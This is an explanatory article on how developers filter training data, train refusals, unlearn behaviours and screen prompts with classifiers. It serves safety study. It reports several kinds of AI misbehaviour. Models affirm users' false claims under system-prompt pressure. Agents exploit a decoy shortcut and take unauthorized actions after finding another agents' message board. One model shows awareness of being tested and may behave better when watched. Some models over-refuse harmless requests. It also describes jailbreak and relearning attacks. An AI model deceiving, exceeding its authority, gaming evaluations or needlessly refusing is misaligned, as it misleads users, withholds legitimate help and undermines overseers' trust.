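# Whether filters and refusal training can remove harmful patterns that language models learn from human text

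## What language models learn from human text, and what removing it would mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by training a neural network on an enormous quantity of human writing, most of it from the web, and then training it further until it behaves as an assistant. The writing includes recipes, court judgments and chemistry lessons, but also fraud scripts, racial abuse, flattery and instructions for hurting people, and the model learns from all of it. Companies that release these models train them to refuse harmful requests. They also screen conversations and sometimes filter the training text beforehand. Researchers disagree about whether these measures remove what a model has learned or only hide it, and about how much useful ability the model loses as a result.

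### Predicting the next token

A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units, and the strengths of the connections between the units are its weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network takes in the beginning of a document and gives a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training software compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and shifts the weights slightly, so that the network would now give that token a higher probability. The software minimises an average, the loss:

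loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the true token at position t, p is the probability the network gave it given the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, a true token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that this process takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. It produces a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained as an assistant.

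A language model needs more than word statistics to predict text well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give the example in *The Persona Selection Model* of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs some version of the method of multiplication. Similarly, a model needs some representation of rivalry and deceit to plausibly continue a story that the researchers gave to a base model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference.

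Every token counts equally in the loss, whatever kind of document it comes from. If a forum quarrel turns abusive, a model that gives insults a low probability has a high loss on the next post. The same is true if it fails to predict the request for bank details in a scam email or the next step in a recipe for a poison. To reach a low loss over all human writing, a model has to predict these passages well too.

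How much of the writing is harmful depends on how harm is defined. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a prompted language model to label three million pages from three web collections used for pretraining. The model labelled between 2.1% and 4.1% of pages as toxic, meaning that they promote harm, and a further 3.4% to 10.6% as neutral discussion of the same subjects, such as news reports of violence or clinical advice on eating disorders. The Microsoft team then gave six base models the openings of 10,376 harmful or sensitive passages. When the opening was toxic, the opening and continuation together were toxic about 76% of the time, compared with about 10% when the opening was safe. These rates overstate what an ordinary user would see, because the team cut each passage at the point most likely to prompt a toxic continuation. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020)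 had already reported that harmless openings could lead pretrained models to produce abusive text, and found such text in the collections used to train several of them.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using sample dialogues and feedback that rewards some replies and penalises others. Anthropic compares this to choosing one character from a cast of heroes, villains, philosophers and programmers. The comparison is consistent with the suspicion that refusal training hides patterns instead of deleting them. Post-training can also make a learned pattern worse. Human raters tend to like agreement, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that pander to users after training on such ratings.

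### Knowledge, tendency and manipulation

Knowledge here means precise facts or procedures that a model can state or use. One example is the fact that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a poisonous gas, which someone could use to write a warning label or to poison a person. Testers can check for knowledge fairly directly by asking a question that has a right answer.

A tendency (many papers write "propensity") is how a model is inclined to behave. In an example of flattery from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku, and the model calls it lovely without mentioning that its syllable count is wrong. More facts about haiku might not help, because the model may be able to count syllables when asked. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) show a reasoning model that correctly answers, when asked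 neutrally, that Concorde was assembled in Filton, but affirms the user's wrong guess when its instructions tell it to please. Removing this tendency means keeping the fact about Filton while removing the link between a kind of situation and a kind of reply, and no particular string of words contains that link.

Manipulation means influencing people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it. A shopping assistant manipulates a hesitant customer when it says that an offer ends in ten minutes and this is false. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in long conversations, includes such false pressure among its 15 strategies, along with false authority and winning trust by catering excessively to the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion. Unlike rational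 persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh, manipulation bypasses or impairs that weighing. Deception is the form of manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses that manipulation is often covert, so the target may not realise how they reached a judgement.

Manipulation should be treated separately from other harmful patterns because it combines an inclination to manipulate with an ability worth keeping, the ability to sense what other people feel. A nurse uses that ability to calm a patient, and a swindler can use it to frighten a victim. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore measured separately how often a model used manipulative cues and how much people changed their beliefs or actions after talking with it. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency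 of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed.

### Four points at which developers can intervene

Data filtering removes text from the training data before the model learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. In their full procedure, a program searches every document for listed keywords, a small classifier scores the documents that contain at least two, and the researchers remove those that score above a threshold. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, filtering may be more effective at preventing help with weapons than at preventing offensive text.

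Refusal training is part of post-training. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with replies that decline or answer safely, or reward the model for producing such replies. They also collect jailbreaks, which are prompts users have devised to get around refusals, and train the model to resist them.

Developers can edit a model's weights to try to remove specific knowledge or behaviour it has already learned. In unlearning, they assemble a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material to leave intact, then train the model to do badly on the forget set while doing as well as before on the retain set. Circuit breaking, a post-training method with a similar aim, preserves the patterns of internal activity that harmless examples produce and pushes those that harmful examples produce in an unrelated direction, so that the processing of harmful material breaks down.

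Screening uses a content classifier to score prompts and replies while the model is in use and block those above a threshold. The classifier may be a separate model or a probe attached to the main model's internal activity. Screening does not change the main model's weights, so anyone who obtains them can run the model without the classifier. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

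Developers commonly use several of these together, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses. Layered protection is a reasonable aim, but it is different from removing harmful patterns, and a good record for the whole system does not show which layer would work alone.

### Three tests of removal

A method has removed a pattern, in the sense that matters for the rest of the discussion, if it passes three tests:

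1. The pattern no longer appears in ordinary use.
2. The pattern does not return easily under further training.
3. Legitimate uses of the same ability survive.

Tang and Khanna judge unlearning by much the same standards, and one method in their experiments passes the first test by a wide margin but fails the other two. They asked two open-weight reasoning models of 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the same questions in two settings. The model saw a neutral prompt in the first setting, while in the second its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) pressed it to agree with a mistaken user or to misstate a fact. They kept the pairs of answers that were true in the first setting and false in the second. They then trained the model to give the answer it had given to the neutral prompt even when under pressure.

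By the usual measures, the method worked. On new questions, deception under pressure fell from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

Tang and Khanna then ran a relearning test, which trains the treated model on examples of the removed pattern and measures how quickly the pattern returns. Ten training steps on deceptive answers raised the share of QwQ's answers flagged by an automatic matcher from 1.1% to 65.2%, close to the untreated model's 71.1%. Ten examples from questions not used in the treatment restored the pattern at least as strongly. Enough training can teach almost any model almost anything, so for comparison Tang and Khanna also trained the untreated QwQ on the same ten examples. It gave in on only 44% of the questions where it had not done so before. A hundred training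 steps on honest answers did not undo the treatment.

The treated models also did poorly on the third test, in which they were asked to keep a harmless secret, such as a surprise. Each kept it in 2 of 30 cases, compared with 27 and 28 for the untreated models. After treatment, QwQ followed ordinary formatting and style instructions in the system prompt 74.8% of the time, down from 94.2%, and followed the instruction never to use commas 20% of the time, down from 100%.

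The reasons are fairly general. In ordinary use, people see only a model's outputs, and many different settings of the weights give the same outputs on the prompts a tester tries. Training stops changing the weights once the outputs are right, which may happen long before the underlying mechanism is gone. Probes of the treated models suggested that they still registered the pressure and that a late correction cancelled its effect. A few steps of training can undo such a correction. The damage to secret-keeping has a different cause. The training answers came from the neutral setting and took no account of the system prompt, so the models learned to ignore the system prompt altogether, which stops the flattery but also much other behavior that depends on the system prompt.

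A model can pass one of the last two tests and still fail the other. Tang and Khanna's improved method adds a short acknowledgement of the pressure to each training answer and mixes in examples of harmless instructions followed properly. After this training, QwQ kept 28 of 30 secrets and had a deception rate of 1.0%, but ten steps of retraining still raised the flagged rate to 59.3%. These results all come from two models and one training run per method, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the pattern.

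### Measuring usefulness

Researchers measure a safeguard's unwanted side effects in three main ways, and the choice of method can determine the conclusion. The easiest is to run a general capability benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU covers undergraduate subjects from chemistry to law, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and GSM8K covers school mathematics. A steady score rules out severe damage but little else. Tang and Khanna's models lost the ability to keep a secret, but their MMLU and GSM8K scores did not reveal the loss because neither benchmark uses a system prompt.

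Tests in fields close to the removed one show more of what a model has lost than an average across many subjects. If developers remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, the model will probably become less useful to virologists and vaccine researchers, but its average score across law, history and arithmetic will barely change. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that the programming skill that makes a model commercially valuable also helps attackers break into computers.

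The remaining measure is the share of harmless requests that the system answers. Over-refusal means declining or blocking a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and testers look for it by writing harmless requests that sound alarming. Someone has to decide which requests count as harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user asking about weaknesses in national plans against biological threats, a question that a civil servant and an attacker might word identically.

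### How filters err

Filters for training text and classifiers for live conversations both miss some harmful items and catch some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter or classifier catches. Precision is the share of caught items that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it catches. If a filter discards an article on suicide prevention because it contains the word "self-harm", that article is a false positive.

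Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, on 491 web pages labelled by human experts. Its precision was 0.80 and its recall 0.51, so most of the pages it flagged were toxic, but it missed about half of the toxic pages. Their own prompted model reached a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Changing a filter's threshold to miss fewer toxic pages generally means wrongly flagging more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err towards removing too much. Their stricter filter removed every document flagged by the keyword list, without checking it with the classifier, and discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

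Precision also depends on how common the harmful items are, so a figure from one setting can mislead in another. Suppose a filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 web pages, of which 4,000 are harmful, it catches 3,200 and wrongly discards 960 harmless ones, a precision of 77%. Among 100,000 chat requests, of which ten are harmful, it catches eight and wrongly blocks about 1,000, a precision below 1%. A false positive rate that a developer can accept when cleaning training data may therefore be unacceptable in a product.

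All these figures also depend on the pages being labelled correctly. Two specialists, each with more than five years' experience of such material, labelled the 491 pages independently, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The prompted model did worse on hate and violence than on toxic pages overall, which Mendu and colleagues attribute to pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it.

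## The case for training models to refuse

Much dangerous knowledge is also ordinary working knowledge. A fireworks technician has to know how to ignite explosives from a distance, and a pharmacist has to know which doses kill. Developers who rely on refusal training therefore leave most of a model's knowledge in place and train how the model responds when someone asks for that knowledge. In terms of the three tests of removal, they want harmful replies to disappear from ordinary use while legitimate uses survive. They can accept a pattern that would return under further training as long as they keep the weights on their own servers, where users cannot freely retrain the model.

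Refusal training also lets a model treat users differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, the company trained GPT-6 Astra to observe stricter limits on eating disorders, graphic violence and several other subjects with users it believes to be under 18. OpenAI can also make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A model that had never read about eating disorders could not be more careful with a teenager and still help a clinician. Rules about conduct are also easier to revise, because a developer can repeat post-training without repeating pretraining.

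### Learning from examples and comparisons

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on thousands of sample replies, with refusals for harmful requests and useful answers for harmless ones. Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, usually computed only on the reply, so the model learns to assign a high probability to refusing when a user asks for a bomb recipe. The harmless examples matter because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything.

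An example of a good reply does not show what makes another reply worse. Preference training supplies the comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare replies to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers A is 50%. If A scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. The assistant then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the assistant may otherwise drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates.

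Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model. For a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β is a positive constant that controls how close the trained model stays to the starting model. The loss falls when A gains probability relative to B. For a harmful request, A might be a refusal and B a set of instructions. For a harmless request that sounds alarming, A would be a proper answer and B a needless refusal.

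Both methods depend on the quality of the comparisons. Bengio and colleagues warn that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. One such flaw is that evaluators like flattery.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three kinds of refusal training on the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first was plain supervised training on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts with sample replies. The second used safety examples in which a written chain of reasoning came before the decision to answer or refuse. The third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), also trained directly on preferred and rejected replies. The researchers tested the models on 420 harmful prompts, some direct and some disguised. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 65.5% of them, compared with 34.3% after plain supervised training,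 6.7% after training with reasoning chains and 1.2% after ORPO. Gemma's rates fell in the same order, from 72.1% to 31.0%, 7.9% and zero. Qwen started at 33.3% and ended between 3.8% and 7.4% with all three methods.

The comparison favours preference training, but the preference-trained models differed in data as well as method, since they learned from 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. They also did less well on 2,000 adversarial prompts from another collection, where the preference-trained Llama gave harmful replies 21.8% of the time. Refusals of harmless prompts rose sharply in most of the trained models, and the methods changed the models' internal processing in different ways. These are small models with a modest amount of safety training, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about the refusal rates of commercial products.

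### Training from written rules

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, starts with a list of written principles. Developers have a model answer a harmful prompt, criticise its answer using one of the principles, and rewrite it. The rewritten answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human judgements about harm in training the reward model. This reduces human labelling and provides a standard that anyone can read, which thousands of separate judgements do not, but the quality of the labels depends on how well the labelling model interprets the principles.

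OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the written safety policy before it replies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Developers attach the relevant policy to a prompt, instruct a model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A judge model that also has the policy discards the examples with unsafe answers. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the recorded reasoning and answer from the user's words alone, so it has to learn the policy well enough to apply it without seeing the text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing or complying correctly.

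A written policy should help with requests that no one foresaw, because the model can reason from a rule instead of matching the request to the nearest example. However, o3 still either complied or refused, and its choice depended heavily on what the request suggested about the user's intent.

### From refusing requests to judging replies

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate the problem with a question about pyrogen, a material commonly used in fireworks. A user asks what battery, wiring and current will reliably ignite a small quantity from a distance. The question is dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate purposes but the answer could also help someone do harm. Nothing in it suggests bad intent, and o3 works out the circuit and recommends components. When the researchers reword the question to sound slightly more sinister while asking for the same information, o3 gives a hard refusal,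 a single sentence saying that it cannot help.

An honest technician can therefore be refused because of an unlucky choice of words, while an attacker who words the request blandly gets a full answer. The researchers gave the bland version to GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to produce safe completions, meaning replies that help as far as the safety policy allows. GPT-5 declined to specify currents, wire lengths or the chance of a misfire, explaining that such detail could enable harm. It referred the user to fireworks safety standards, a licensed pyrotechnician and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. This reply gives an honest technician less than o3's full answer but much more than the hard refusal.

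Safe-completion training begins in the same way as deliberative alignment, except that the examples cover three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless questions directly, gives general guidance where the policy restricts detail, and otherwise declines with a brief reason and an alternative. The larger change comes in reinforcement learning, where two reward models score each reply between 0 and 1. One scores its safety, s, and the other its helpfulness, h. The reward is their product:

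reward = h × s

When the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, full instructions for a dangerous procedure that score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety earn zero. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.1, and an equally safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness earns 0.6. If the scores were added instead, the dangerous instructions would earn 1.0, nearly as much as the refusal's 1.1. But multiplying the scores rules out only replies with a safety score of zero. A borderline reply that scores 0.5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness earns 0.5, more than a fully safe reply that scores 0.4 for helpfulness. Whether the reward discourages borderline replies therefore depends largely on how severely the safety model marks small violations.

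The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative, so the model can still receive a reward when it must withhold the answer.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to suit safe completions. Under the old policy, a model had to refuse any prompt that asked for advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled such a request. Under the new one, the test is whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may answer a question about car thieves' tactics with a broad overview of commonly known methods, but not with working instructions. The user's intent still matters. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse politely even if the information requested would otherwise be acceptable. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes safe completions as part of a wider shift in post-training research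 from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

### What OpenAI's comparison found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and had the same architecture, amount of safety training and non-safety training data, but one learned to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, are commercial products that differ in many respects besides their safety training. The researchers drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing, and generated four replies from each model to each prompt. A reasoning model labelled each reply safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious.

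In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer. Overall safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same, though it declined slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scale, on which a hard refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with safety education or general guidance gets a 2. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but its other improvements may account for part of the difference.

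The study also measured how harmful the unsafe replies were. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. This supports the claim that withholding detail can limit the harm when a model misjudges a request, without making the model less useful.

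Human reviewers gave similar verdicts to the automatic grader's on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people compared each pair of replies without knowing which model had written which and without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They also judged a third fewer of the safe-completion model's replies clearly unsafe. This agreement makes it less likely that the results only reflect the automatic grader's preferences. OpenAI still designed the study, trained the models and chose the prompts, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

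### Harmful replies in current models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, reports scores for individual categories of harm. OpenAI based the test conversations on real ChatGPT traffic and chose cases that its existing models were handling badly. According to the GPT-5 system card, it introduced this test because recent models did almost perfectly on an older one. OpenAI runs the models at their lowest reasoning settings and switches off the surrounding safeguards, so the scores reflect the models' own training. The table converts these scores into the percentage of replies that broke OpenAI's policy.

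| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Extremism | 5.7 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Hate | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Self-harm | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Gore | 17.3 | 23.5 | 13.5 |
| Sexual content | 3.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.1 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

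These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would encounter, because the test consists of hard cases. A newer model also does not always behave better. Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content, and their other differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI adds a further safeguard in the product to block graphic erotic content.

In Anthropic's basic test, a model replies once to each request. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from 2025, describes requests on a wide range of topics in the company's usage policy, including both clear violations and harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless reply to 98.76% of the violating requests. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of 97.84% for that model and about 99.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added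 a category for illegal and controlled substances and rearranged others since earlier cards, so small differences from older models mean little.

These figures also can't be used to rank the two companies, because Anthropic's test includes many plainly harmful requests, while OpenAI's concentrates on past failures. The commentary in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* calls Anthropic's test saturated because Opus 4.5 scored 99.78%. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports that harmless response rates remained high and that refusals of harmless requests were among the lowest of any recent model. The safety instructions in the system prompt used on Anthropic's website further improved the model's handling of harmful requests, which suggests that training alone had left room for improvement.

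Determined users still sometimes get past refusals, but training has made this much harder, at least on OpenAI's tests. On adversarial prompts about biology, violence and computer attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused unsafe help between 91.5% and 98.3% of the time, depending on the category, compared with between 5.8% and 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The contrast exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of them came from an attacking model that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra had not just memorised the test.

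### When the model acts

The single-reply tests all measure whether a model refused or produced acceptable text. But an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, can do harm without producing any objectionable text. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, accept that refusal works for harmful content, because the harm lies in the text and withholding the text prevents it. They argue that the harm of an action depends on how it relates to what the user authorised. The same command to delete a customer's account may be routine maintenance or sabotage.

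Their criticism of the usual score follows from its definition. An agent scores 1 if it refuses a malicious request or complies with a benign one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a user asks two agents to tidy a folder. One uses a tool with access to that folder only, and the other uses a tool with access to the entire account. Both complied with a benign request, so both score 1, although the second took far more power than the job required. Li and Zhao would instead require an agent to meet three conditions:

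S* = C × R × B

C is 1 if the agent accomplishes what the user intended, R is 1 if it stays within the authority granted, and B is 1 if it is not obeying a malicious request or an instruction planted in material it has read. A failure on any of them makes the whole score zero, so an agent that refuses needlessly, which fails on C, scores the same as one that takes excessive access, which fails on R.

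Li and Zhao also argue that safety training can make agents worse. In one experiment they cite, developers trained a model to reject prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in documents or web pages that an agent reads. The model rejected more than 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark, but it carried out 78% of attacks that presented account deletion as a routine demonstration. The original model refused the example of these attacks that Li and Zhao describe. In multi-step tasks, models with such training failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless jobs, compared with 3% for the model without it. Li and Zhao think the trained models had learned to react to suspicious wording. Training against injected instructions is narrower than the refusal training in commercial models, so these results do not show that refusal training in general makes agents less safe.

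Their remedy is to enforce permissions outside the model. A separate program would compare each proposed action with what the user had authorised, then allow it, narrow it or pass it to a person. They also say that training cannot instil restraint at all, because the model has no access to the limits of its authority. This seems too strong. An operator can often state those limits in the system prompt, and a model can then learn to follow them, though someone still has to decide what the limits are. An outside check would still be useful when the model fails to follow them.

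Developers would probably reply that they no longer judge agents by refusals alone. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include agentic tasks in which graders assess the model's actions as well as its final message. OpenAI also monitors the model's tool use in its public products, so it does not rely on training to prevent every bad action. Anthropic tests misuse of coding and computer-use agents. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests of this kind about as often as its recent models did, and still helped with harmless and dual-use security work.

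OpenAI's results lend some support to both sides. In one test, agents working on difficult hacking exercises found a decoy offering an illegitimate way to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. Counting refused requests would not have revealed Sol's failing. In another test, agents found a message board used by what appeared to be other agents. Sol then performed a specified unauthorised action in 52% of the runs in which it found the board, and Astra did so in none. Better training may therefore improve restraint as well as refusal, contrary to Li and Zhao's strongest claim. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In a separate simulation of coding work inside the company, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 8.83% of runs, so it may behave better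 when tested than it does at work.

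## The case for screening prompts and replies with classifiers

Even a well-trained model will sometimes comply with a request it should have refused. Developers who rely on screening therefore place a content classifier between the model and the user. In their view, a harmful pattern may stay in the model as long as the classifier stops it from reaching anyone. The classifier has a single job, so developers can train it without affecting how well the main model writes or reasons. It should also be quick to repair. When someone finds a new way to misuse the model, the developer can retrain the small classifier, ideally within days, instead of the large model.

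Some of Anthropic's researchers turned to classifiers after being disappointed with refusal training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that training a model on attacks that had worked against it did not reliably protect it in other settings, such as computer code. They also compared safeguards on a sample of prompts that people had written to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model without safety training gave substantial harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a safety-trained model did so for about 14%. Adding a classifier for prompts reduced the rate to 2%, and adding another for replies reduced it to 0.5%.

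The starting rate was low, probably because the attackers had altered many questions so much that the answers no longer helped them. The test also used Claude 3.5 models, and the results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that refusal training has improved since. But the large gap between 14% and 0.5% explains why Anthropic put so much work into the second layer.

### Building a classifier from written rules

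Sharma and colleagues begin with a constitution, a plain-language list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. In their chemical weapons example, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying controlled chemicals, while the permitted list includes school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household products. They found the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal because it gives the classifier examples of harmless chemistry to contrast with dangerous chemistry.

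A language model without refusal training then writes requests covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model discards any accidental refusals. Software translates and rewords the examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, and the researchers add harmless requests collected from contractors. Because the labels follow from the rules, developers don't have to gather and label real conversations about weapons. To cover a new danger, they change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

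The researchers fine-tune two language models on these examples, one to judge prompts and one to judge replies. (Developers use similar classifiers to filter training text.) The reply classifier produces a score after every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. Its training minimises

loss = λL + Σₜ H(y, pₜ), where H(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after t tokens. L is the ordinary next-token loss, which discourages overfitting, and λ sets its weight. If a reply is harmful, a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the classifier learns to raise its estimate as early as it can. The reply stops when the estimate crosses the threshold. In a test on about 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, harmful information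 appeared before the stop in 1.17% of cases.

### A robust prototype and a usable successor

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could defeat a prototype. About 183 people made serious attempts, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. Each had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained one, even when the researchers accepted answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give. Some reports described strategies that got answers to several of the questions.

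The researchers think partial leaks matter less than universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simple example, a person succeeds at each step 95% of the time with full instructions and 50% of the time with half the detail. If the safeguards allow full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest, the average chance of success per step is 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps then falls from about 8% with full instructions to about two in a million. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a person gets only one try at each, so it overstates the protection against someone who can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes.

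The prototype was far too strict for a product, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. The researchers then built a more permissive version that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of automated attacks of kinds it hadn't been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a more noticeable increase among chemistry questions. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, this version had been tested only against automated attacks, and it was the stricter prototype that had withstood human attackers.

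### Checking everything cheaply and a little of it carefully

The first classifiers scored prompts and replies separately, but a reply can look harmless on its own and harmful when read with its prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an exchange classifier, which scores the reply as it is generated, together with the prompt. Paid attackers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system, and found two in 226,000 attempts on the new one. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack obtained substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers.

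To reduce the computation needed for screening, the Anthropic team used linear probes. As a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The team estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

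Training a probe to judge unfinished replies takes some care. Suppose that two replies share a harmless opening, but only one goes on to describe a weapon. If the training loss counts every token equally, the probe learns to give the opening a 50% chance of being harmful, because half of its examples carry that label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token according to the probe's current score:

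wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over the scored positions in the exchange. Tokens with low scores get little weight, so the probe isn't penalized for treating the opening as harmless. A high score anywhere in a harmless reply gets a lot of weight, as it should, because one false alarm is enough to cut the reply off.

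In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The probe can have a low threshold because crossing it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Combining the scores also improves accuracy. They agree less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers do, so one often catches what the other misses.

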